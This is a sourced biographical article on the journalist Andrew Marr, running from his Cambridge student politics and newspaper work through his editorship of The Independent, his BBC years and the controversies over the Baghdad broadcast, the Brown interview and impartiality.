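# Andrew Marr: a career in British political journalism

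## From Cambridge to political journalism, up to 1996

Andrew Marr, born in Glasgow in 1959, is a British political journalist. He edited The Independent, a national newspaper, from 1996 to 1998, was the BBC's political editor from 2000 to 2005, and then presented the BBC's main Sunday political interview programme for 16 years. Since 2022 he has presented his own programme on LBC, a commercial talk radio station, and written for the New Statesman, a left-leaning weekly magazine where he is now editor at large.

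### Cambridge and student politics

After schools in Dundee, Fife and Musselburgh, Marr went to Trinity Hall, a Cambridge college, in 1977 to read English, according to Trinity Hall's *Mr Andrew Marr*. He left with a first-class degree. By his own later account he was a "raving leftie" as a student, and he picked up the nickname "Red Andy". He was already interested in left-wing politics at eleven, when he asked the Chinese embassy for copies of the Little Red Book, the collected sayings of Mao Zedong, and handed them round his preparatory school.

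Writers sometimes call Marr a former Maoist, a label that seems to fit the schoolboy better than the undergraduate. Oborne (2003), in *Decline and fall of the Hooray Henry*, an article for the conservative weekly The Spectator, described the student Marr as wearing a goatee and a flat cap modelled on photographs of Lenin. He also carried a denim bag from which a Trotskyist paper, Socialist Organiser, often stuck out. Trotskyists, followers of the Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky, were rivals of the Maoists on the far left. Anderson (2004), in *What's Wrong with British Journalism*, a column for the Labour-left weekly Tribune, likewise remembered a "bearded badge-wearing paper-selling Trot". Both men were teasing him, but they wrote from opposite political sides and agree on the faction. Marr also belonged to the Socialist Campaign for a Labour Victory, a pressure group that left-wing Labour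 members had founded.

In about 1978 members of an undergraduate dining club threw Marr head first into the pond at Pembroke College. According to Oborne, Marr said the students were looking for Jews and took him as second best. Oborne did not believe this. He thought Marr's beard, cap and newspaper were enough to provoke them, and said there was no more antisemitism among Cambridge students then than in 2003. Oborne only asserted that last point, whereas Marr had experienced the attack himself.

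Marr did not stay on the far left. Anderson approvingly described his later course as a journey "from darkness into light", and in 2022 Marr told the journalism trade publication Press Gazette that he was "a fairly centrist social democrat".

### The Scotsman and the lobby

In 1981 Marr joined The Scotsman, the Edinburgh daily, as a trainee and junior business reporter, and he also did general reporting. According to *Andrew Marr*, a biography by his agent, Mary Greenham, he moved to London in 1984 as the newspaper's parliamentary correspondent, and he became its political correspondent in 1986.

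The two London job titles traditionally meant different work. A parliamentary reporter sat in the press gallery above the House of Commons and wrote up what MPs said in the chamber. One political commentator, interviewed by Web of Stories, recalled that gallery reporters used to owe their readers "a fairly faithful account" of the day's debate. A political correspondent tries to find out what ministers and MPs are saying to each other outside the chamber, and needs to belong to the lobby to do so.

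The lobby is the group of accredited journalists who work inside Parliament and receive government briefings, often on the understanding that they won't name the source. It is named after the members' lobby, the small foyer at the entrance to the Commons chamber where MPs gather before a vote. In *The Leper in the Commons*, Oborne described how a lobby pass helped a new political correspondent in the early 1990s who knew very little about the Commons. On most days, after his newspaper's final edition had gone to press, he could stand in the foyer, watch the intrigue and introduce himself to any MP he liked.

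Briefings from the prime minister's office were the more contentious half of the arrangement. In the 1980s the prime minister's spokesman told lobby reporters what the government wanted known, and they printed it without saying where it came from. Press Gazette's *The high principles of Anthony Bevins* (2001) called this a conspiracy to pass off official statements as something else, using phrases such as "I am reliably informed". The briefings gave reporters a steady supply of stories that sounded exclusive and let Downing Street get its line into the newspapers without having to answer for it.

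A newspaper's political editor is its senior political journalist, who leads its coverage of government and Parliament and manages its political correspondents. A chief political commentator writes signed opinion and need not manage anyone. This distinction matters for one of the disputed dates below.

Marr has described the craft he learned as "a proud trade based on deep and constantly accumulated knowledge". In a BBC News profile he listed what political journalists had to do: study election statistics, get to know the MPs in their area and read each new political memoir. They also needed enough history not to confuse Bevan with Bevin, or Crosland with Crossman. (All four were Labour cabinet ministers of the post-war decades.)

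### The launch of The Independent

Marr owed his next job to Anthony Bevins, a political journalist who had worked for the Sun, the Mail, The Times and The Observer, among others, and who became his mentor and close friend. In 1986 Bevins was about to become the first political editor of an as yet unnamed national daily. Andreas Whittam Smith, City editor of The Daily Telegraph, was founding it with two colleagues, Matthew Symonds and Stephen Glover. Bevins gave him what Marr calls "a tap on the shoulder", and Marr joined the launch staff as a political correspondent.

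In *I count myself lucky to have worked for Andreas Whittam Smith*, Marr recalled that the plan was to boycott the lobby's briefings and so break the system. He thought the old lobby was a secretive club that served Downing Street and harmed everyone else, except perhaps reporters who could hint to their editors that they had been talking to the prime minister. More than one political correspondent warned him to have nothing to do with the newcomer.

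A newspaper that stayed out of the briefings had not promised to keep them confidential. When its reporters found out what Bernard Ingham, Margaret Thatcher's press secretary, had said in private, they could print it under his name, and other newspapers then had little reason to keep concealing him as the source. Colleagues from rival papers resented this, and Marr remembered shouted confrontations and a press gallery that was at times "deeply unpleasant".

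Marr claims that the boycott slowly made the old system impossible. Press Gazette gave Bevins the same credit, adding that by 2001 newspapers openly attributed such statements to the prime minister's official spokesman. Both accounts are tributes to men who had just died, so they are probably somewhat generous. The lobby itself survived, as Oborne's evenings in the foyer show, but over several years the prime minister's spokesman ceased to be anonymous.

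Marr's colleague Bevins was difficult for any government to deal with. At one election press conference he kept his hand up until Thatcher had taken every other question, then asked why, if she admired the National Health Service so much, she did not use it. Marr called Bevins "one of the century's most remarkable political journalists" at his memorial service in 2001, according to The Independent's *Hundreds gather to honour Anthony Bevins*.

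Marr has been just as warm about the newspaper. He remembered new friends on floral sofas in barely furnished offices, arguing over what position the paper should take on monetarism, Israel or the Soviet threat to Germany. He still considers that short period "the golden age", and he told Press Gazette in 2022 that his favourite editor was Whittam Smith.

### Back to The Scotsman, then The Economist

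Marr left after about two years. His biographies begin to disagree here about where he went and what he did when he returned to The Independent in 1992. The earliest is *Marr to edit 'Independent'*, a 1996 news item in The Independent. The newspaper ran two more in 2005, both titled *Andrew Marr*: the introduction to a readers' interview and, a month later, a long profile with a dated career summary. The table also includes a BBC News biography, the reference entry *Marr, Andrew William Stevenson* and his agent's page.

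| Biography | Political editor of The Scotsman | At The Economist from | Role at The Independent before 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent, 1996 | wrote for it after the 1986 launch; no title given | no date | political columnist |
| The Independent, 2005 interview | by 1986, before the launch | no date | chief political commentator |
| The Independent, 2005 profile | 1988 | 1989 | chief political commentator |
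| BBC News | "1986", after two years at The Independent | 1988 | chief political commentator |
| *Marr, Andrew William Stevenson* | 1988 | 1988 | chief commentator |
| Mary Greenham | not mentioned | political editor in 1986 | political editor |

The second spell at The Scotsman almost certainly happened. The 1996 item, published by the newspaper that employed him only eight years after the event, puts The Scotsman after the launch. Trinity Hall also lists the political editorship. The year must be 1988. The BBC has him leaving in 1986 after two years at a newspaper founded that same year, which is impossible, but the date makes sense as a slip for 1988. 5x15's *Andrew Marr*, a speaker's biography, repeats the slip. The spell was evidently short, which may be why some biographies leave it out.

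The date he joined The Economist is less certain. According to the BBC News profile, he left after four years, which points to 1988, and two of the biographies that give dates agree. The 1989 date could still be right if he moved around the turn of the year. His agent's date of 1986 cannot be right, because Marr was helping to launch The Independent then.

Marr was political editor of The Economist, a weekly magazine that has long supported free markets, and contributed to Bagehot, its column on British politics. The column is named after Walter Bagehot, the Victorian editor of the magazine who wrote *The English Constitution*. Marr has said The Economist was the first employer to pay him properly.

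Marr later said that his time there also "changed me quite a lot" and "made me question a lot of my assumptions". He has called these years his "Thatcherite period", though he seems to have been at least half joking. The work he published in the next few years was not Thatcherite, but it showed a distrust of central government that a Thatcherite could have shared.

### Columnist and author

Marr returned to The Independent in 1992. Most of the biographies say he came back as chief political commentator, while his agent says political editor. The first is more likely, because the newspaper called him "the political columnist" in 1996 and the prizes he won in between were for columns. He may have been political editor for a time, though, and the published record does not rule out his agent's account.

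His first book, *The Battle for Scotland*, came out the same year. It has a political purpose and traces the history behind Scotland's sense of nationhood and its political will. Scotland then had no parliament of its own, and whether it should have one was a political issue throughout the decade. Marr updated the book in 2013, shortly before the referendum on Scottish independence.

*Ruling Britannia: The Failure and Future of British Democracy* followed in 1995 and widened the subject from Scotland to the whole British state. As the subtitle indicates, Marr thought British democracy was failing, and his remedies were largely constitutional. According to Anderson, Marr used the book and his columns to back devolution (the transfer of powers from London to the nations and regions), proportional representation (which would match a party's share of seats in the House of Commons to its share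 of the vote) and radical reform of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. Anderson also listed closer European ties, redistribution and the welfare state. He shared these views, and called them the causes of "the thinking democratic left".

In May of that year, Marr debated the proper size of the state in *State of the argument* (Marr, 1995), an exchange of letters in the magazine Prospect. He granted that food hygiene inspectors, left to themselves, become "madly bossy and intrusive". But he had caught hepatitis after a meal in a fish restaurant the year before, and he doubted that anyone could persuade the country that hygiene laws were a form of oppression. He was willing to see the state cut back, but he thought Whitehall, the central civil service, was "incompetent and ignorant" about much of the country and should give up far more power to local politics. He then broke off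 to get back to Harold Wilson, the former Labour prime minister, whom he called an "apostle of the corpulent state".

This was an unusual mixture for a columnist of the left, and it suited the politics of the time. Tony Blair had become Labour leader in 1994 and was remaking the party as New Labour, which proposed constitutional reform and had much less faith in state ownership. In a 2005 profile, The Independent rated Marr among the most insightful writers on New Labour's rise "because he was so close to it". He got good material from that closeness, and later critics used it to argue that he was too friendly to Blair.

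In 1995 Marr won Columnist of the Year at both the British Press Awards and the What the Papers Say Awards, the awards of a long-running television programme about the press. On 15 May 1996, aged 36, he took over as editor of The Independent.

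## Editor of The Independent, 1996 to 1998

### The newspaper he inherited

The Independent had been losing readers for six years when Marr took over. It sold about 280,000 copies a day, down from 423,000 in March 1990, Glover noted in *Since sales went down, all else has failed at the Indie*, a Spectator column about Marr's first two weeks. Glover, one of the paper's three founders, had fallen out with the other two and now wrote about the press.

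Two companies owned most of The Independent. Mirror Group, publisher of the Daily Mirror, had run the paper day to day since 1994. Tony O'Reilly's Dublin company, Independent Newspapers, had bought a stake the same year, and by 1997 each held 46 per cent. Mirror Group's chief executive, David Montgomery, was a determined cost-cutter, and more than 40 journalists had lost their jobs earlier in 1996. Ian Hargreaves, a former editor under Montgomery and so hardly neutral, wrote in *Monty* that Montgomery got through seven editors, himself included, at the daily and its Sunday sister in four years, and would never agree a budget for more than a few weeks.

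The paper was also losing a price war. In September 1993 The Times, owned by Rupert Murdoch, cut its price from 45p to 30p. Its sales rose from about 370,000 to nearly 800,000 over the next four years, according to The Spectator's *Why Mr Murdoch's price war is a war on quality* (1997). Murdoch could cover the losses with money from his other businesses, including the satellite broadcaster BSkyB, but The Independent had no similar support. It lost about 80,000 buyers, according to the article, while The Guardian and The Daily Telegraph gained a few. Opponents called the price cut predatory pricing, meaning selling cheaply to drive competitors towards ruin, but the Office of Fair Trading, the competition regulator, found nothing objectionable in it.

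The price war did not start the decline, though. The Independent's sales had already dropped to 326,000 in the month before it began.

### Poster front pages and the redesign

Marr had edited nothing since his school magazine, according to Anderson, but he changed the front page at once. He led with long features, analysis, large photographs and drawings. He led on a Degas exhibition at the National Gallery the morning after John Major, the Conservative prime minister, declared what Glover called war on Europe over beef. The Daily Star was the only other paper that did not lead on Major's declaration.

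The Independent did this partly for commercial reasons, as it depended more than its rivals on casual sales at newsagents, where a striking front page could win buyers. Glover worried that readers would stop relying on the paper for solid news, since the front page seldom had more than three pieces and perhaps only one was news. He still doubted that anyone could do better in Marr's position.

Later in 1996 Marr took a far more radical plan to O'Reilly's house in Ireland, where the Dublin company's executives were holding their annual meeting. Ivan Fallon, who worked for the South African side of the business, was there. As Fallon recalled in *My Trade* (2004), a review of Marr's book of that name, Marr had asked what newspapers might look like if nobody had invented them before. His answer was a front page designed like a poster, with one image and a short essay running round it. The sample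 showed a gun barrel from top to bottom, a feature on gun crime and nothing else. O'Reilly told Marr privately that he liked the design, then added: "I thought exactly the same about New Coke." (New Coke was the reformulated Coca-Cola that American drinkers rejected in 1985.)

That meeting may be why some accounts date the redesign to 1996, but readers did not see it until September 1997. In his *Letter from the Editor* (1997), published on 19 September, Marr thanked them for writing in about the new paper. In his next *Letter from the editor* (1997), a week later, he compared a first week at a reduced price with a second at the usual 45p. The relaunch therefore came in the week beginning Monday 15 September.

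The published redesign was milder than the version Marr had shown in Ireland. He explained in The Independent's *OUR CHANGES*, on the day the redesign appeared, that the front page would carry the best picture and the best piece of writing available, beside a panel listing the day's main stories. Inside, he grouped stories by subject, so that environmental stories from several countries, for example, would share a page instead of being divided between home and foreign news. Each page had a label, and a short paragraph above each main story summarised it. Marr and a small group, including the London designer Vince Frost, had worked on the design over many evenings and tested printed copies on panels of commuters. He admired La Vanguardia of Barcelona and Libération in France, but said he had copied no foreign paper.

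The advertising agency M&C Saatchi supplied the slogan, "It's changed. Have you?", which echoed the paper's 1980s launch slogan, "It is. Are you?" The first issue cost 20p, according to The Media Leader's *Changes At The Independent*. Marr insisted that this was only an introductory offer.

Marr soon reported success. He wrote that most letters were friendly and that early reports from newsagents put sales at least 20,000 a day above normal, though he did not expect the increase to last. The most hostile group was "older journalists". He singled out a former editor of The Independent on Sunday, evidently Glover, as a "professional mourner" who had been announcing the paper's death almost monthly for years.

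### Why sales fell

Glover was right about the sales. The Independent's September average was 288,182, almost 12 per cent up on August, but Glover (1997), in *More money on promotion, less on journalism*, pointed out that The Guardian's sales had risen nearly 11 per cent. The death of Diana, Princess of Wales, on 31 August had increased sales of newspapers of every kind. By mid-October The Independent's sales had fallen to about 266,000, according to unofficial estimates. The Irish Times' *£12m revamp fails to halt slide at the London `Independent' group* then reported a fall of almost 12 per cent between November and December, to the lowest figure in The Independent's history.

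Half-yearly averages come from two trade reports, The Media Leader's *National Newspaper ABC Summary* (1998) and The Media Leader's *National Newspaper ABC Round-Up* (1998).

| Period | Average daily sale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | 423,000 | Glover |
| Month before The Times cut its price, 1993 | 326,000 | Glover |
| May 1996, Marr becomes editor | about 280,000 | Glover |
| December 1996 to May 1997 | 256,645 | The Media Leader |
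| September 1997, relaunch | 288,182 | Glover |
| November 1997 | 256,840 | The Irish Times |
| December 1997 | 227,060 | The Irish Times |
| December 1997 to May 1998 | 220,903 | The Media Leader |
| May to October 1998 | 222,188 | The Media Leader |

The price war explains much of the loss between 1993 and 1996, but not the drop at the end of 1997. Price-cutting was less fierce that year than in 1996, according to The Media Leader. Other broadsheets also had to compete with a cheap Times, but their sales fell much less. In the six months to May 1998, The Independent sold 13.9 per cent fewer copies than a year earlier, while The Daily Telegraph sold 5 per cent fewer and The Guardian 1.3 per cent fewer.

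That makes the redesign a likely cause of the fall in sales, though the timing doesn't fit well. In November, two months after the relaunch, sales were almost exactly what they had been in the spring. In March 1998 Marr told readers that he would not restore "the previous design", so his successor had evidently dropped it within weeks, yet sales did not recover and stayed at about 220,000 through the summer and autumn.

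A small advertising budget is a weaker excuse. The Irish Times' *New look planned for UK daily* put the campaign at £12 million. The Spectator's figure for the relaunch was only £4.5 million, but even that was a lot for a paper that had lost £15 million the year before. Glover complained that the owners spent millions on promotion while cutting journalism, and dismissed eight more journalists just as the new paper appeared. The television advertisement was also poor, and neither Marr nor his deputy saw it until it was too late to object.

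The redesign brought no lasting gain and probably drove some readers away, but Marr tried it on a paper that was already short of reporters. Fallon called what followed "one of the most calamitous slides in newspaper history". The paper had lost more copies between 1990 and 1993, before Marr was editor. By 2004, Fallon was also running the company whose executives Marr's book had criticised. Fallon conceded that the slide "wasn't all Marr's fault" and that the bosses at Mirror Group had made Marr's life miserable.

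### The dismissal

In November 1997 The Spectator reported that Montgomery and his managing director, Charlie Wilson, had been trying to get rid of Marr, whom the Mirror people thought "stuffy and stuck-up". They preferred Rosie Boycott, the editor of The Independent on Sunday and a co-founder of the feminist magazine Spare Rib. O'Reilly admired Marr and had so far protected him.

That protection ended in late January 1998. The Irish Times' *Marr is replaced as editor of London `Independent'* reported that Marr learned on a Thursday evening that he should not come to work the next day. The board had offered to make him editor-in-chief, in charge of the comment pages and the leaders (unsigned editorials giving the paper's view), with Boycott running the rest of both papers. Marr saw this as being "kicked upstairs" and refused. The Independent's own announcement, *New editor for `Independent'*,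 gave no reason for the change.

According to one account, Marr lost his job because he would not cut the production staff to five subeditors, the journalists who check and shorten articles and write headlines. The Independent later described him in a list of its former editors as "Sacked for refusing to implement job cuts". The Irish Times confirmed that he had refused to make £4 million of savings, but its unnamed sources said this had nothing to do with his leaving. The sources may have been speaking for the owners, who were about to cut another 20 jobs.

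Nick Cohen, a journalist who had worked at the paper in the mid-1990s, attributed Marr's dismissal to political pressure. He wrote in *Cruel Britannia* (1999) that Alastair Campbell, Tony Blair's press chief, had demanded that Montgomery dismiss Marr over an article about Blair and Europe.

Marr published *Cry 'God for Tony Blair, England and The Sun'* (1997) on 23 April, eight days before the general election that made Blair prime minister. On 22 April, Blair had written in The Sun, Murdoch's tabloid, that with St George's Day approaching "some will argue that there is another dragon to be slayed: Europe". Marr called "some will argue" a "weasel phrase" and found the tone indistinguishable from that of the Conservative right. He added that Blair sounded much more pro-European in front of other audiences.

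This reminded Marr of John Major. At a Conservative conference years before, he had met a pro-European MP and then a fierce Eurosceptic who were both delighted with Major, then a little-known minister, because each thought Major agreed with him completely. Marr argued that this habit of seeming to agree with both sides later weakened Major as prime minister, because both factions felt cheated. He also warned that Britain could not stay in the European Union forever if its leaders only ever described the EU as a threat. Blair, he argued, would have to betray either the tone of his Sun article or "our nation's better future".

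Some evidence supports Cohen's story. Hargreaves wrote that Montgomery gave New Labour both money and flattering coverage in the hope of kinder media regulation, so he had a motive to please Campbell. Campbell was also willing to pressure journalists. Glover's *CONTROL FREAK OUT OF CONTROL* described how two attacks by Campbell and a colleague had left BBC reporters frightened of an official complaint. But the dismissal came nine months after the article, and in between Montgomery's company paid for Marr's relaunch. Cohen was also a committed opponent of New Labour.

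The dispute over job cuts is a better-supported explanation for Marr's departure, since both the paper and The Irish Times recorded that he resisted them. It was probably one part of a longer quarrel between Montgomery, who wanted a cheaper and more popular newspaper, and Marr, who wanted a serious one. The failed relaunch gave Montgomery an opportunity to remove Marr as editor, and Marr's refusal of the lesser job made his departure certain. If Campbell did complain, he was asking for something Montgomery already wanted.

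The staff's feelings about Marr are harder to judge. Anderson and Fallon both suggest that he lost the journalists' confidence, while Socialist Standard's *Greasy Pole* says they gave him a "banging out", the printers' traditional farewell with hammers.

### The return and the shared editorship

Marr returned within two months, when O'Reilly's company bought out Mirror Group in March 1998 and made him editor-in-chief alongside Boycott. "Well, all right then, I was fired," he told readers in *Richard and Judy commandeer the deck of our refitted vessel* (1998). Staff had already nicknamed the pair "Richard and Judy", after a married couple who presented daytime television.

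Marr ran the leaders and comment pages of both papers, and Boycott ran the rest. It was almost the job he had turned down in January, but this time the owners had promised money for journalists and told the two editors to make the paper more serious, the reverse of what Montgomery had wanted.

The arrangement lasted about six weeks. Glover (1998), in *At the Express and the Indie*, attributes the idea to Ben Bradlee, the former editor of The Washington Post, who sat on the board. American newspapers often separate news from opinion this way, but Marr also had ill-defined authority over Boycott's news pages and overruled her on several important matters. Within two or three weeks she was looking for another job, and in late April she left to edit the Express.

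Marr was then sole editor for about a week. The owners appointed Simon Kelner, who had worked on the paper at its launch and was editing the Mail on Sunday's Night & Day magazine. Marr had threatened to resign if they did so, according to The Media Leader's *Marr Quits As Independent Editor*, and he left in May. Kelner had asked him to stay as a political columnist, but Marr later wrote that Kelner was not his "cup of tea". In The Irish Times' *New editor for `Independent'*, the company said Marr had left "to progress other career opportunities".

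Kelner got the money that Marr had lacked. In *The Indie has improved, but the Sindie has the better thinkers*, Glover (1999) found that the paper had more space, more journalists and "proper news" after nine months of O'Reilly's ownership.

In 2003 Kelner's Independent began publishing in tabloid format, with great success, and the following year Marr claimed that this had been his idea. He may well have proposed it, but he was not the first. Hargreaves remembered Montgomery enthusing about a tabloid Independent in 1994 or 1995. According to a 2003 account in The Independent, Fallon took the plan for the eventual version to O'Reilly, and the art director, Kevin Bayliss, designed it. Fallon conceded only that the tabloid's front pages did what Marr had "distantly glimpsed".

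### Columnist again

Marr went back to writing columns, for the Daily Express, where Boycott was now his editor, and for The Observer, a liberal Sunday newspaper. The Observer soon made cuts of its own, but The Independent listed him among the columnists who kept their places.

Marr wrote more bluntly than an editor usually can. In a February 1999 column about racism, he called himself a "pampered white liberal" and said that education would not be enough. He said the final answer was "the vigorous use of state power to coerce and repress", including a new Race Relations Act. Four years earlier, he had wanted central government to give up much of its power.

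Marr also moved into television. BBC Two broadcast his three-part series *The Day Britain Died* from 31 January to 2 February 2000, following the current affairs programme Newsnight each night. The series, which had an accompanying book, was a personal reflection on the state of the nation and appeared soon after Scotland got its own parliament.

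## At the BBC, 2000 to 2021

### Political editor

Marr became the BBC's political editor in May 2000, three months after *The Day Britain Died*, and kept the job for five years. Newspapers had paid him for his opinions for much of the previous decade, but he now had to keep them to himself because the BBC requires due impartiality. Its journalists must not take sides or give their own views on political controversies, and viewers should not be able to tell how they vote. "Due" means that the balance should suit the subject, so a reporter need not give a fringe figure as much time as a minister.

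Staying impartial is harder for a political editor than for most BBC reporters. On the evening bulletins, the newsreader asks the political editor, who is often standing outside 10 Downing Street, what the day's events mean. In a minute or two, the editor has to explain who is winning, who is in trouble and what will probably happen next, without appearing to take sides. Marr used a columnist's similes and waved his arms a lot, a habit impressionists copied.

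Before the Iraq war, Marr flew to Moscow with the prime minister, Tony Blair, who wanted Vladimir Putin's backing for the invasion. Marr recalled years later, in a radio monologue published by ATV Today, that Blair's spokesman had told the reporters what a great statesman Putin was. Marr won a Channel 4 award for political journalism in 2001, and BAFTA, the British film and television academy, gave him its Richard Dimbleby Award for factual presenters in 2004.

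### The Baghdad broadcast

Marr now regrets his best-known report as political editor. On 9 April 2003 American troops reached central Baghdad and pulled down a statue of Saddam Hussein. That night, reporting from outside Downing Street for the BBC's News at Ten, Marr described ministers wandering around "with smiles like split watermelons". Blair had said that the allies could take Baghdad without a bloodbath and that Iraqis would celebrate, and Marr declared him "conclusively right" on both points. Marr said that Blair's critics would not thank him, "because they're only human", but that it would be ungracious of them to deny that he was now "a larger man and a stronger prime minister".

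The wording comes from David Edwards's *Vindication A Statue Falls*, which quotes the broadcast at length to attack it. Edwards and David Cromwell edit Media Lens, a website that criticises mainstream journalism from the left. The two men asked Marr how he could call Blair vindicated. The fall of a statue did not settle whether critics of the war were right to argue that Iraq probably had no usable weapons of mass destruction, and that an invasion would bring chaos and more terrorism.

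Marr replied that he had said only that Blair was right about the capture of Baghdad and the reaction of Iraqis. He agreed that the weapons still had to be found, and said the broadcast was not his or the BBC's final judgement on the war. Edwards and Cromwell (2003), in *How Andrew Marr got carried away*, answered that correctly guessing how quickly a city would fall could not make Blair a larger man. Tim Llewellyn, a former BBC Middle East correspondent, told them that Marr was poor on foreign affairs and had no idea how badly the war could still go for Blair.

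Edwards and Cromwell were campaigners, and one of their charges looks unfair. Marr had also said that the "slightly tawdry arguments and scandals" of the pre-war months were now history. Edwards thought he meant the arguments over the government's disputed evidence about Iraqi weapons, but Marr was describing "a faint air of pointlessness" in Downing Street, which sounds more like a reference to the domestic rows of 2002.

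They were right on the main point. The phrase "larger man" was simply praise, and nobody ever found the weapons. Even the two predictions that Marr thought proven were open to argument that night. Edwards noted that the BBC's website counted only "dozens" of Iraqis celebrating at the statue, and quoted an American analyst who thought that more than 10,000 Iraqi soldiers must have died.

Marr later agreed. In March 2023, on the 20th anniversary of the invasion, he told LBC listeners that the report was "terribly badly misjudged" and that he felt ashamed of it. He remembered it as more admiring of Blair than it was, saying he had hailed him as "a great Prime Minister". He said he had sounded hostile to the war for months and had expected a bloody battle outside Baghdad involving British troops. Relief may therefore explain his tone better than loyalty to Blair, whom he had attacked in print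 in 1997.

### *My Trade*

The following year Marr published *My Trade*, a history of British journalism mixed with memoir. In it he wrote that a journalist delivering a news report should be "studiously neutral" and should "convey fact, and nothing more".

The Baghdad broadcast plainly fails that test, but any political editor would find it hard to pass, because newsreaders ask them what events mean as well as what happened. Marr's rule suits a report of a vote or a resignation, but the live conversation that follows needs a looser one. Perhaps political editors should say how strong a politician's position is without revealing whether they are glad about it.

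The book also advises readers on how to spot weak reporting. Marr suggests answering "no" when a headline asks a question, because a newspaper that really had found the cure for a disease, for example, would have left out the question mark.

Marr stepped down as political editor after the May 2005 general election, saying he wanted more time with his family. The BBC hired Nick Robinson from its commercial rival ITN to succeed him.

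### The Sunday programme

Marr took over the BBC's Sunday morning political slot on 11 September 2005 from David Frost, the interviewer best known for questioning Richard Nixon about Watergate. Frost was retiring after years in the slot. The BBC first called Marr's programme Sunday AM, then renamed it The Andrew Marr Show in September 2007. It ran on BBC One until 19 December 2021.

The format changed little. For an hour, usually from 9am, Marr talked to guests in the studio. Two or three of them, often journalists or celebrities, began by going through the Sunday newspapers. Marr then interviewed politicians, normally one cabinet minister and one from the opposition, and somebody well known from outside politics. He also interviewed foreign leaders, including Dmitry Medvedev while he was president of Russia and Morgan Tsvangirai while he was prime minister of Zimbabwe. The programme included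 short news and weather bulletins, and a musician usually played at the end.

A minister's appearance could supply Monday's headlines, so Marr and the politicians both prepared heavily. Marr told Press Gazette that from Monday to Thursday he read everything, had coffees and lunches with politicians and colleagues, and thought about the shape of the next programme. On Fridays and Saturdays he and his researchers planned the likely course of each interview. For a question about vaccine passports, for instance, they worked out what the minister would probably say, what Marr should ask next, and which quotation from 18 months earlier would show that the minister had changed position. He knew from private conversations that the politicians were rehearsing the same exchange. He went to bed between eight and nine on Saturday night, was in the office before six, and went home after the programme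 to sleep for exactly one hour.

With a plain question and little pressing, Marr got Boris Johnson, then prime minister, to say in January 2021 roughly how far apart referendums should be. Johnson had said that they should happen only once in a generation. Marr asked what the difference was between the English having a vote on leaving the European Union and Scotland having one on leaving the United Kingdom. Johnson replied that Britain had voted on Europe in 1975 and again in 2016, which "seems to be about the right sort of gap", The Herald reported. By that reckoning, Scotland, which held its referendum in 2014, would wait until about 2055 for another.

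### Gordon Brown and Barack Obama

Marr's interview with Gordon Brown on 27 September 2009 went wrong over one question. Brown was prime minister, an election was due within months, and Labour's annual conference was about to open in Brighton. Most of the interview was about the economy and Brown's leadership. Near the end, Marr raised something he said everybody in Westminster had been talking about. He said many people used "prescription painkillers and pills to help them get through", and asked whether Brown was one of them. Brown said no and complained that such questions were becoming too common in British politics.

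Hundreds of viewers complained to the BBC. Peter Mandelson, a member of Brown's cabinet, called the question intrusive and blamed extreme right-wing bloggers for the rumour behind it. Critics in the press traced the rumour to a single blog post by John Ward, who admitted to Channel 4 News that he had no proof.

Barney Jones, the programme's editor, defended Marr. Charles Clarke, a former Labour home secretary, had recently suggested that Brown might stand down on health grounds, and Jones argued that a prime minister's fitness for the job was a proper subject for a long interview. That is a good reason to ask about Brown's health, including his eyesight, which Marr also raised, but a poor one to ask about pills, when the only evidence was gossip. Brown's denial on national television also gave newspapers a reason to print the rumour.

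In 2012 Marr told the Leveson Inquiry, a public inquiry into the conduct of the press, that the question was reasonable but "wasn't worth it". He thought he had won important concessions from Brown on the economy, and the headlines had ignored them. Brown had not seemed annoyed afterwards, and it took Marr about an hour to realise what he had done. By 2022 he was less defensive, and told Press Gazette that the question was his biggest mistake.

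In the same conversation he chose Barack Obama as his best interview. He misremembered it as taking place a day after Osama bin Laden "had been seized in Pakistan". American forces killed bin Laden on 2 May 2011, and the BBC broadcast the interview on 22 May, just before Obama's state visit to Britain. The raid was still the main news, and Obama told Marr that he would order another like it if he had to. Marr admired the way the president anticipated each question and answered with humour, "but tough".

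### Radio, history and a recalled book

From 2002 until he left the BBC, Marr also presented Start the Week, Radio 4's Monday morning discussion programme. A few guests, usually with a new book, play or piece of research, discuss their own work and one another's. A single edition might bring together a historian and a physicist or a poet. Politics is only one of the subjects, which range from ancient history to genetics. Marr usually had three books to read for the programme while he was preparing his Sunday programme.

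Marr's television histories made him known to people who did not watch political interviews. *Andrew Marr's History of Modern Britain*, five one-hour films about the country since 1945, ran on BBC Two in 2007 and won the BAFTA for best specialist factual programme the next year. *The Making of Modern Britain* (2009) covered 1901 to 1945. In 2012 BBC One showed his series *The Diamond Queen*, about Elizabeth II, and *Andrew Marr's History of the World*, which covered the whole of human civilisation in eight episodes. He wrote a book to accompany each of these four series. He also made programmes about Darwin, very large cities and Britain seen from the air.

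The book accompanying *A History of Modern Britain* was a bestseller, but it wrongly said that Erin Pizzey, a campaigner against domestic violence, had once belonged to the Angry Brigade, a group that carried out bombings in Britain in the early 1970s. Pizzey said she had been at a meeting where members discussed bombing Biba, a London fashion shop, and had threatened to go to the police. She took legal action, and in March 2009 the publisher, Macmillan, recalled the unsold copies. It paid her damages and reissued the book without the claim.

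In January 2013 Marr had a stroke, which left him with limited movement on his left side. Guest presenters ran the Sunday programme until he returned that September.

### Complaints about impartiality

In October 2006, at a BBC seminar on impartiality, Marr said that the corporation was "not impartial or neutral". He said it was a publicly funded, urban organisation that employed unusually large numbers of young people, members of ethnic minorities and gay people. He thought this gave it "a cultural liberal bias" more than a party-political one.

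This claim was about shared assumptions, such as which opinions seem normal to a newsroom and which seem odd, and would be hard to test by counting minutes of airtime. The complaints about Marr's own work were usually narrower. Viewers of various political views objected to a particular remark or tone of voice.

In March 2014, six months before Scotland's independence referendum, Marr interviewed Alex Salmond, the Scottish first minister. Marr said he thought an independent Scotland would find it hard to get back into the European Union, and critics accused him of campaigning. He replied that he was only reflecting what José Manuel Barroso, the president of the European Commission, had told him on the programme a month earlier. That may well be true, but he had said "I think". Interviewers have to put the other side's case, and they usually protect themselves from this accusation by saying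 whose case it is.

Scottish nationalists complained again in late 2020, when Marr told Nicola Sturgeon, Salmond's successor, that her public claims about schools and the coronavirus did not match reality. Some viewers compared him to an "attack dog", according to The Herald, but the BBC cleared him of bias. Weeks later it dismissed about 2,000 complaints that he had been biased against Johnson in the interview about referendums.

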